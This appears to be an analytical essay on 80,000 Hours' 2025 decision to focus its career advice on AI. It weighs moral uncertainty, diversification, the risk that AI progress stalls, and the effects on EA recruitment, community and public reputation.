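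In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) argues that the evidence on such questions is too weak to support much confidence in any cause. Davis thinks it is easy enough to show that saving 100 lives is better than saving ten, but that choosing between preventing malaria and preventing pandemics requires an ethical theory, a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and a view about the value of people who don't exist yet. Philosophers mostly defend their answers by showing that the alternatives have unintuitive implications. In a 2013 thesis, Nick Beckstead tested the main views about creating extra people against a dozen cases, and on Davis's reading, every view had at least one problem.

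Davis also compares these debates with an imaginary dispute in biology, in which ten theories compete to explain something like the origin of life. Experts have disagreed for decades, no decisive experiment is likely, and each expert has built a career on one theory. An outsider shouldn't give any theory much more than a 10% chance, and Davis thinks even an expert would struggle to justify much more than 20%. On this view, an effective altruist who is 90% sure of an ethical theory is far too confident.

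People who accept their uncertainty need a way to combine the views they find plausible, and the choice of method can matter more than the views. For example, a donor might give 20% credence to an ethical view on which an AI safety grant is worth 1,000 units of good, and 80% to a view on which the same grant is worth 5. A malaria grant is worth 10 on both views.

- If the donor averages the values, the AI grant is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 5 = 204, and easily beats the malaria grant at 10.
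- If the donor follows the most likely view, the malaria grant wins by 10 to 5.
- If the donor divides the money in proportion to credence, 20% goes to AI and 80% to malaria.

The average is also very sensitive to extreme views. Even if the donor gave the first view only 1% credence, the AI grant would still score higher, by about 15 to 10. Philosophers call a method "fanatical" if a tiny chance of something huge always outweighs everything else. Averaging also assumes that both ethical views measure good on the same scale, which is disputed.

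Davis found the same pattern with a tool that Rethink Priorities built for comparing such methods. With identical beliefs and facts, some methods gave at least 75% of the money to global health, others to animal welfare, and others to catastrophic risks. In one test, adding a project on less cruel pest control to the original nine substantially changed the results under one method. Even slight risk aversion tended to favour global health and animal welfare.

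Davis takes all this as a reason for humility and some evidence for diversifying, but doesn't work out a full case for it. Davis still thinks it is possible to show that some charities are better than others.

Worldview diversification, which Coefficient Giving practises, is the best-known way to act on this kind of uncertainty. The funder tries to do as much good as possible by the standards of each set of values it supports. The proportional split in the example is a simple version, and it prevents any single philosophical mistake from wasting all the money. It also sacrifices less good than it might seem to, because the best opportunities in any cause run out as more money arrives. But a donor who trusts the averaged values will think it sacrifices a great deal, since it moves 80% of the money from a grant worth 204 to one worth 10.

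A commenter on the Forum version of Davis's essay argued that ethics may be partly like choosing a career, where a person can reasonably form firm convictions after careful thought without waiting for experts to agree. The commenter added that experts are often confident themselves, so it would be odd to call confidence a mistake and still defer to them. Davis replied that the comparison gave too much weight to what a person happens to like, and that the exchange was another case of two people trading analogies with no decisive evidence on either side. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a related point about more radical doubts. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to the satisfaction of those who disagree, they would have almost no beliefs left.

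These replies show that a person may act on a conviction, but not that an organization advising hundreds of thousands of strangers should rely on one. 80,000 Hours seems partly aware of this problem. In its post about removing the experienced roles from its job board, it cited Davis's arguments as a reasonable basis for thinking that the work it no longer listed could do just as much good.

### May one organization specialize?

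The usual answer is that the case for diversification applies to the movement as a whole, not to each organization in it. An investor can own a fund that buys only energy shares and still have a balanced portfolio, and 80,000 Hours can likewise concentrate on AI if other organizations cover other causes. Its staff made this argument after the announcement, noting that they didn't expect all of EA to take the same approach and that CEA had promised to remain general.

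zdgroff was not satisfied. In zdgroff's view, ranking existential risk above everything else probably requires strong concern for the far future, and perhaps fanatical reasoning as well, so an organization that began with a general mission shouldn't give AI overwhelming priority. Staff replied that the risks from AGI are high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, though it may require some concern for people who don't exist yet. zdgroff disagreed "but not strongly", and personally also thought AI was probably the most pressing problem.

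Other commenters debated which role 80,000 Hours should fill. One argued that EA needs an organization that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. Another replied that EA also urgently needs a strong career service for AI, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate for that too. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years and which one another organization could fill more easily.

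One commenter suggested that organizations running something close to a natural monopoly, such as the EA Forum or university groups, have a special duty to share it. Career advice is different, because Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already existed and others could start. By that standard, 80,000 Hours was free to specialize, although it had given competitors little warning.

The argument from specialization is sound as long as the movement as a whole stays balanced, and money in EA has remained fairly spread out. The argument would fail if many organizations read the same forecasts and each separately decided that it should be the one to specialize, because the movement could then become concentrated on AI without anyone having chosen that. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, sees a version of this problem inside any organization, because it is hard to stay open to changing course while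 pursuing the current one with enough focus.

### What if AI stalls?

Håkon Harnes, another commenter on the announcement, asked whether 80,000 Hours had considered its reputation. Harnes argued that if AI levelled off at "impressive but clearly non-transformative capabilities", the decision could damage the organization's credibility for years. 80,000 Hours had spent a decade earning trust as an adviser on many causes, and Harnes thought a separate organization for AI would put less of that trust at risk.

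80,000 Hours accepted the risk. It said it would tell readers how uncertain the timelines were, and that slow AI progress would probably be worse for its own impact "but better for the world". One commenter asked why people worry so much about the embarrassment of being wrong and so little about the credit for identifying the most important problem early. Another welcomed the change, having feared that large EA organizations would react too slowly to AI.

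Both mistakes are costly, and a simple model shows how to weigh them. Let *p* be the chance that AI stalls, *c* the cost of having concentrated on it in that case, and *d* the cost of having waited if AI doesn't stall. Concentrating is the better choice when

*p* < *d* / (*c* + *d*)

If waiting would do three times as much harm as a mistaken move, it makes sense to concentrate unless the chance of a stall is above 75%. If waiting would do a third as much harm, the threshold falls to 25%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about *c* and *d* rather than about AI. People who valued the old 80,000 Hours highly assign a larger value to *c*, and may oppose the change even if they share the organization's timelines.

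The separate organization Harnes suggested would have lowered *c* but raised *d*, because a new website takes time to build an audience. Staff gave this as one reason to change the existing site.

Events since then have favoured 80,000 Hours. AI hasn't stalled, and an adviser that had ignored it in early 2025 would look out of touch by late 2026. But the organization has also become more exposed to a wrong forecast by narrowing its job board further. Its wording has softened, and it now writes of AGI "within the next decade", so a disappointing 2030 would no longer prove it wrong. That protects its reputation but makes it harder to tell when the strategy has failed.

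### What would make 80,000 Hours turn back?

In March 2025, one commenter proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum per year, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter left the numbers for 80,000 Hours to fill in. The promise would reassure people in other causes that EA's focus on AI couldn't become permanent just because of a temporary emergency.

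In its announcement, 80,000 Hours gave two examples of the warning signs it planned to identify: new information about where AI was heading, and new information about the organization's ability to help. Staff added in the comments that they would look for unexpected downsides and check whether events matched their expectations. Neither the announcement nor their comments included a number or a date.

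The documents it has published since then don't supply them:

- The September 2025 review kept to "backward-looking updates". It reported that the change had gone well internally, with more energy and excitement among staff, which is good for morale but doesn't test the bet.
- The update for the second half of 2025 admitted to a missed target for clicks on the job board, but didn't connect any target to the strategy.
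- In the May 2026 strategy statement, 80,000 Hours wrote that its activities would change if it stopped thinking AI was the most pressing problem, without describing what would change its mind.
- The July 2026 post on the job board came closest. It acknowledged that jobs in other areas would become relatively more important if AI reached a plateau, but gave no way of recognizing one.

80,000 Hours may have an unpublished list of signs. Such a list would help it make decisions, but outsiders couldn't check whether 80,000 Hours was following it.

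Good conditions are harder to write than they appear in the proposal. FrontierMath would have looked like a demanding benchmark in March 2025, but 18 months later models had solved nearly all of it and it was still unclear whether AGI was close. A condition about investment or benchmarks would also test only the timelines. The case for concentrating could weaken for other reasons, for instance if AI safety became so well staffed that one more person made little difference, or if the people 80,000 Hours places turned out to achieve little. A better promise would also cover those possibilities, and would commit 80,000 Hours to a public review instead of an automatic reversal.

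Individuals have written such conditions for themselves. A first-year university student who commented on the February 2025 post gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040 and 50% by 2060. The student decided to prepare for the later dates, because rushing through a degree to compete for AI jobs would leave only shallow skills if AI came late. But the student also proposed switching to AI safety if, for example, conservative superforecasters predicted AGI before 2040 or there were a national emergency. Todd's results suggest that superforecasters would give that signal late. Still, the student stated what would change the plan, which 80,000 Hours has not done publicly.

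### Choices that hold up either way

People who can't tell which forecasts are right can look for choices that do reasonably well whether AI comes early or late. Several commenters on the February 2025 post suggested such choices. One recommended prioritizing early warning of pandemics and preparations to recover from them over slower projects such as large cuts in nuclear arsenals. Another estimated that the Shrimp Welfare Project's work on stunning shrimp would keep half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years. Harnes has asked whether people who expect superintelligent AI soon, and have no reliable way to influence it, should give much more to near-term causes now. He was surprised not to see anyone doing so.

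A choice can be good on both timelines without being the best on either, so someone confident in their forecast may still prefer a riskier option.

| Decision | Transformative AI within about 5 years | Transformative AI in 20 years or more | Good under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced manager moves into AI safety | Can help immediately | Still useful, and the manager can usually move back | Mostly |
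| A student rushes through a degree to work on AI | Right if a job follows quickly | Leaves shallow skills | No |
| A graduate takes a junior job that teaches general skills | Leaves only a few years to use them | A strong start in any cause | Partly |
| A donor pays for bednets now | Most of the benefit comes before AI does | Full benefit | Yes |
| A funder pays for pandemic early warning and respirators | Helps against AI-assisted attacks | Helps against natural outbreaks too | Yes |
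| A funder backs a long campaign to cut nuclear arsenals | Probably too slow | Could be very valuable | No |
| 80,000 Hours publishes conditions for reviewing its strategy | Costs little | Makes a mistake easier to correct | Yes |

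## What did the concentration cost the community?

Even if 80,000 Hours is right about AI, its shift toward AI may have harmed the effective altruism (EA) movement. Members worried that newcomers would lose their main way into the movement, that people would stop comparing causes, and that anyone working outside AI would have less reason to take part. In September 2026 the Trump administration also began attacking EA by name. Much of the evidence on these costs is anecdotal, and the best surveys predate the shift.

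### Newcomers

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved, about the same as the 58% in *EA Survey 2022*. Almost 16% had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, including about a quarter of those who had joined most recently. These figures are probably a little high, because 80,000 Hours sent many of its own users to the survey. Excluding those respondents lowers the 59% to 53%.

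Many people come to EA through global health or animal welfare and take AI seriously only later. One French commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement had found the site while looking for career advice, and would almost certainly have skipped a site about AI. The commenter later managed the French translation of the career guide, co-founded a fundraising organization, and gave more to AI than to any other cause. A site that leads with AI might lose some people who would eventually have helped with AI.

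University groups had a more immediate problem. An organizer at the University of Chicago wrote that the group had always asked people finishing its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would now probably stop. A former organizer of the group added that the chance of a personal call was a strong incentive for new members. Binksmith, the chief of staff at 80,000 Hours, suggested that groups offer a choice of advice services, send people to conferences, and explain what 80,000 Hours might overlook.

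Another commenter said that sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours now felt like a bait and switch, because all its advice led to AI. Someone replied that if 80,000 Hours already had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better to say so. That seems right. Before the announcement, the Chicago organizers had felt uneasy about presenting the service as general when they knew it leaned heavily toward AI.

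One person thought they might be good at AI safety but had decided against it, partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". Staff said this was one reason they didn't recommend the field to everyone. But a newcomer who reacts the same way will now find less new material on the site about other topics.

Staff expected to lose some people. Messinger called the effect on recruitment "definitely a hit", but thought the change was worth it and said AI already feels very real to some people. Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into EA, though it might attract more older people and others who respond to urgency. Bowerman, the chief executive, said the organization's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Nick Laing, a critic who works in global health, answered that 80,000 Hours plays an enormous part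 in recruitment whatever its purpose.

In a 2023 supplement to the *EA Survey*, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if EA had supported different causes. If 80,000 Hours introduces a quarter of newcomers, and 31.5% of them now turn away, EA loses about 8% of its newcomers. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher because 80,000 Hours also helps many people who first heard of EA elsewhere. It could also be lower, since some of the 31.5% joined because of AI, and some newcomers who turn away would find another way in. Respondents to the *EA Survey* mostly said that EA's principles mattered more to them than its particular causes, which is another reason to expect a smaller loss.

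EA as a whole doesn't seem to have shrunk in 2025, since *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues) reports growth at CEA. But that growth doesn't show how many potential members looked at 80,000 Hours, saw a site about AI, and left.

### A separate name

The most popular alternative among critics was to launch the AI work under a new name and keep at least a small general service at 80,000 Hours. A commenter named Rocky liked the new direction but thought newer projects couldn't soon replace a site with thirteen years of refinement, high search rankings, and readers' trust. Rocky also argued that short timelines make some other careers more urgent, because if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they accept the forecast.

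Koehler slightly favored changing the existing site over adding a second one, perhaps called "10,000 Hours". Koehler also thought that starting a new organization would take a lot of work when the change was urgent. Cody Fenwick, a colleague, added that the general career guide would remain a central part of the site, so the site would change less than it seemed.

Building an audience takes years. That is a good reason to use the existing site for AI if time is short, but it also makes the lost general service hard to replace.

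As a compromise, another listener suggested that other groups make episodes about their own causes and release them on 80,000 Hours' podcast channel, with 80,000 Hours free to reject any that weren't good enough. The listener cited an episode on insects that seemed to have drawn many people to the subject, and doubted that those people would otherwise have worked on AI. The arrangement would have taken fairly little of 80,000 Hours' staff time. The podcast team replied by explaining how much it would still cover other causes itself, but didn't take up the idea.

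### Warning and tone

Some members minded how 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI more than the shift itself. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated described being a young newcomer who had moved from clinical medicine toward biosecurity after finding the site's list of problems and getting its career advice. They thought the focus on AI might be justified, but knew of no consultation or warning beforehand. Several other organizations had also recently changed their programmes or funding, and together these changes made EA feel unreliable.

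BiologyTranslated suggested that large organizations announce such changes some months ahead and answer questions about them, even if they have already decided. With that notice, Probably Good could have expanded and university groups could have revised their courses.

One commenter replied that advance notice would mainly have softened the shock. In this commenter's view, 80,000 Hours is independent, EA isn't a democracy, and organizations should do what they think best. Another thought that EA's institutions had steered people toward AI for years and the announcement only made this official. This second commenter added that young people could now judge the advice more easily because 80,000 Hours was open about it. BiologyTranslated found this partly persuasive.

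80,000 Hours didn't need to give community members a vote on the change, but some notice would have been reasonable. It had discussed the change for more than a year, so it could probably have given the services it was about to recommend a few months' warning. It did coordinate with those services before it cut its job listings in July 2026.

Laing also found the announcement tone-deaf. It was upbeat, and in his view it barely acknowledged that people in global health and animal welfare might feel sidelined, or that fewer people might find EA. Bowerman apologized and said he should have done more to reduce the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the post mainly for clarity and brevity, wished it had shown more awareness of the downsides. Barnes, who runs the job board, wrote of hating "that this is the timeline we're in", and Laing thought the post should have opened with a sentiment like that.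 But another reader found the announcement clear and sober, and appreciated that it invited others to fill the gaps.

### Do people still compare causes?

In a 2025 essay, Reardon, the former 80,000 Hours adviser, raised a more philosophical worry. He had noticed that people who once called themselves effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety. He saw the clearest example in 80,000 Hours, which, in his reading, had existed to compare problems and was now declaring the comparison finished.

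Reardon thinks this is dangerous because AI safety is only a means to a better world, and people who pursue a means for long enough tend to forget what it was for. An organization might work on minor but respectable AI issues to gain influence that it intends to use later to prevent a catastrophe. By then it may have hired people who don't share the original aim, or have grown used to being respectable. He had met people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and still didn't seem to know that anyone worried about human extinction.

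His other evidence is weaker. He describes a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when he would once have expected around 70%. But he says he fictionalized the account, and diet is an indirect sign of whether people think carefully about causes. He also didn't believe the movement had reached a crisis.

A commenter set out three ways in which the drift could happen:

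- People keep gathering influence and never judge that the time has come to use it.
- Each compromise slightly changes their values, which makes the next compromise easier.
- They care about status, as most people do, and move from a community that admires reducing extinction risk to one that admires something else.

Koehler shared several of Reardon's worries but thought he had misdescribed 80,000 Hours. Every organization has to aim at something more specific than "the good". 80,000 Hours used to aim at useful career changes in general and now aims at making AGI go well, but it chose both for the same reason. For example, Koehler said the web team wanted readers to learn to think about impartiality and scale as well as AI, even though this made the site more complicated. Koehler also said Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups, catastrophic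 misalignment and the welfare of digital minds.

These examples show that staff were still thinking about what does the most good, but they were comparing one AI problem with another. Reardon was also worried about comparisons between AI and other causes. An organization that spends little time on those causes is less likely to notice if one of them becomes more important.

In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (September 2025) argued that 80,000 Hours' web team should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging people to join the community. This was a personal view, not the organization's policy, but it influenced the team's strategy. MacAskill's proposal that EA take on many more AGI-related problems would also keep people comparing causes, though mostly within a world that AI is changing.

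Koehler accepts one part of the complaint, that EA feels less like an open question than it used to, because shorter timelines leave less time for debate and make people readier to act while uncertain. Koehler thinks that it is reasonable to be sad about this, but also that EA was always meant to do good as well as discuss it.

### What do members outside AI still gain?

In March 2026 Reardon published a more hopeful essay, *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again*. He wanted to revive local communities by teaching newcomers to reason about the world's problems from the beginning, instead of mainly offering them comfortable research jobs. A commenter who works outside AI doubted that this could succeed, and asked why anyone else should stay if EA's leaders consider the choice of cause settled in favour of AI safety, which has its own community.

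The commenter argued, mostly on practical grounds, that the average member outside AI gained less from EA in 2026 than in 2022. At EA conferences, these members increasingly talked to people who couldn't help with their work or who looked down on it. Friendships became harder to form as members' basic beliefs diverged. Forethought's predecessor had funded dozens of doctoral students from many fields and brought them to Oxford for a month. Forethought now concentrates on advanced AI and mostly publishes its own employees' research.

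The commenter also claimed, wrongly, that funding outside AI had disappeared. Another person pointed out that Founders Pledge had directed $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, and that only 10 of 148 jobs recently added to Probably Good's board were explicitly in AI safety. The commenter admitted to exaggerating, but still saw fewer fellowships and small grants for individuals than five years earlier. That surprised the other person, who listed several current programmes.

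Both could be right, because large grants to health charities do little to help a researcher find a fellowship or meet useful people. The commenter later said that many members outside AI already agree that AI is the most important issue. They have doctorates, jobs and contacts in other fields, often because they followed EA's advice ten years ago, and don't want to start again. Someone in global health who can attend two conferences a year may learn more at global health conferences.

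Reardon replied that EA had never been the best professional network for established specialists. He thinks it helps people choose a field and then stay motivated and informed about the world's other problems. He agreed that the people running CEA and 80,000 Hours had mostly lost interest in views about causes that don't take transformative AI seriously, but noted that CEA still invites people from other causes to its conferences and supports groups that discuss those causes.

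Reardon's reply doesn't fully address the complaint, because a specialist in AI safety can still find plenty of colleagues at an EA conference. The commenter suggested that EA might work better as a moral community, or as a social community like a debating club, where members share a way of thinking but do their work elsewhere. Reardon liked both ideas.

### How members rank causes

The members themselves are less concentrated on AI than this exchange might suggest. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses from 2024 and published the results in December 2025. AI risks and global health were tied for the highest average rating:

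| Cause | Called it the top priority | Called it a top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015, global health was clearly ahead of other causes. But some of the latest changes may reflect who stopped answering after 2022, when around 3,000 people rated causes.

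The split between more and less engaged members is larger. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, which in this survey include AI and other catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. If highly engaged members are also the most likely to attend conferences and work at EA organizations, someone in global health will meet fewer people with similar priorities there than the overall ranking implies.

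The survey can't show why the split exists. People may come to prioritize AI as they learn more about EA, or those who prefer other causes may lose interest and drift away. The second possibility would support the commenter's complaint. An earlier community survey, which Berg quotes, had already listed the focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism as the first reason people were unhappy with EA.

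Respondents in 2024 also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from members with different priorities. If members who focus on other causes stop coming, those who stay, including people who work on AI, lose that benefit.

### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking EA. President Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior official there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. According to Scribner, Sacks, a Trump adviser, included EA-linked groups in what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted stricter regulation.

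Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to new laws. EA was an easy target because 70% of its members leaned left in the 2024 survey, and most were white, male and highly educated. The campaign hadn't obviously made people less worried about AI. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

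Members mostly responded by explaining how much else EA does. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, says that AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but it would be false to say EA *is* AI safety. He adds that global health has received much more money for many years. That is true of EA-related donations as a whole, though Coefficient probably gave more to AI than to global health in 2025.

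Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues that critics judge the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved roughly 340,000 lives, and the movement's early funding for campaigns to build more housing. Even within AI safety, Olvera says, most people work on specific problems such as cybersecurity or computer chips, and only one wing thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. Olvera suspects that some in that wing privately believe the risk is smaller but express certainty to make people act. This is a guess based on conversations, and it could be unfair to people who mean what they say.

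Others defended the work on AI itself. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at EA's New York conference in October, had found the focus on AI off-putting at first but now thought he had been "totally wrong". He said that nobody would take the risks very seriously without EA's early efforts.

EA's work on AI clearly helped make it a target. The administration wanted faster development and less regulation, while EA donors had funded AI safety work for about a decade and people with links to EA worked at the leading companies. Those links also leave EA open to the opposite criticism, that it is too close to the industry. The growth in AI grants probably made EA more conspicuous.

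The attacks have much less to do with 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision. If 80,000 Hours had kept its general service, Coefficient would still have funded AI safety, and Anthropic's early staff would still have had ties to EA. Some of the ridicule was unrelated to AI. A White House memo accused EA of preferring "shrimp over families", a jibe at its work on animal welfare. Critics on social media singled out some members' support for open borders, and FTX had damaged EA's reputation years earlier.

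It is too early to know whether the attacks have done lasting harm. Zach said in November that people were curious about EA and that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance in New York, but chief executives have good reason to sound confident. Olvera thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement, since many people now join it without interest in EA. That might eventually make EA less of a target. In the meantime, a bednet charity that calls itself part of EA may be blamed for opinions about AI it has never expressed.
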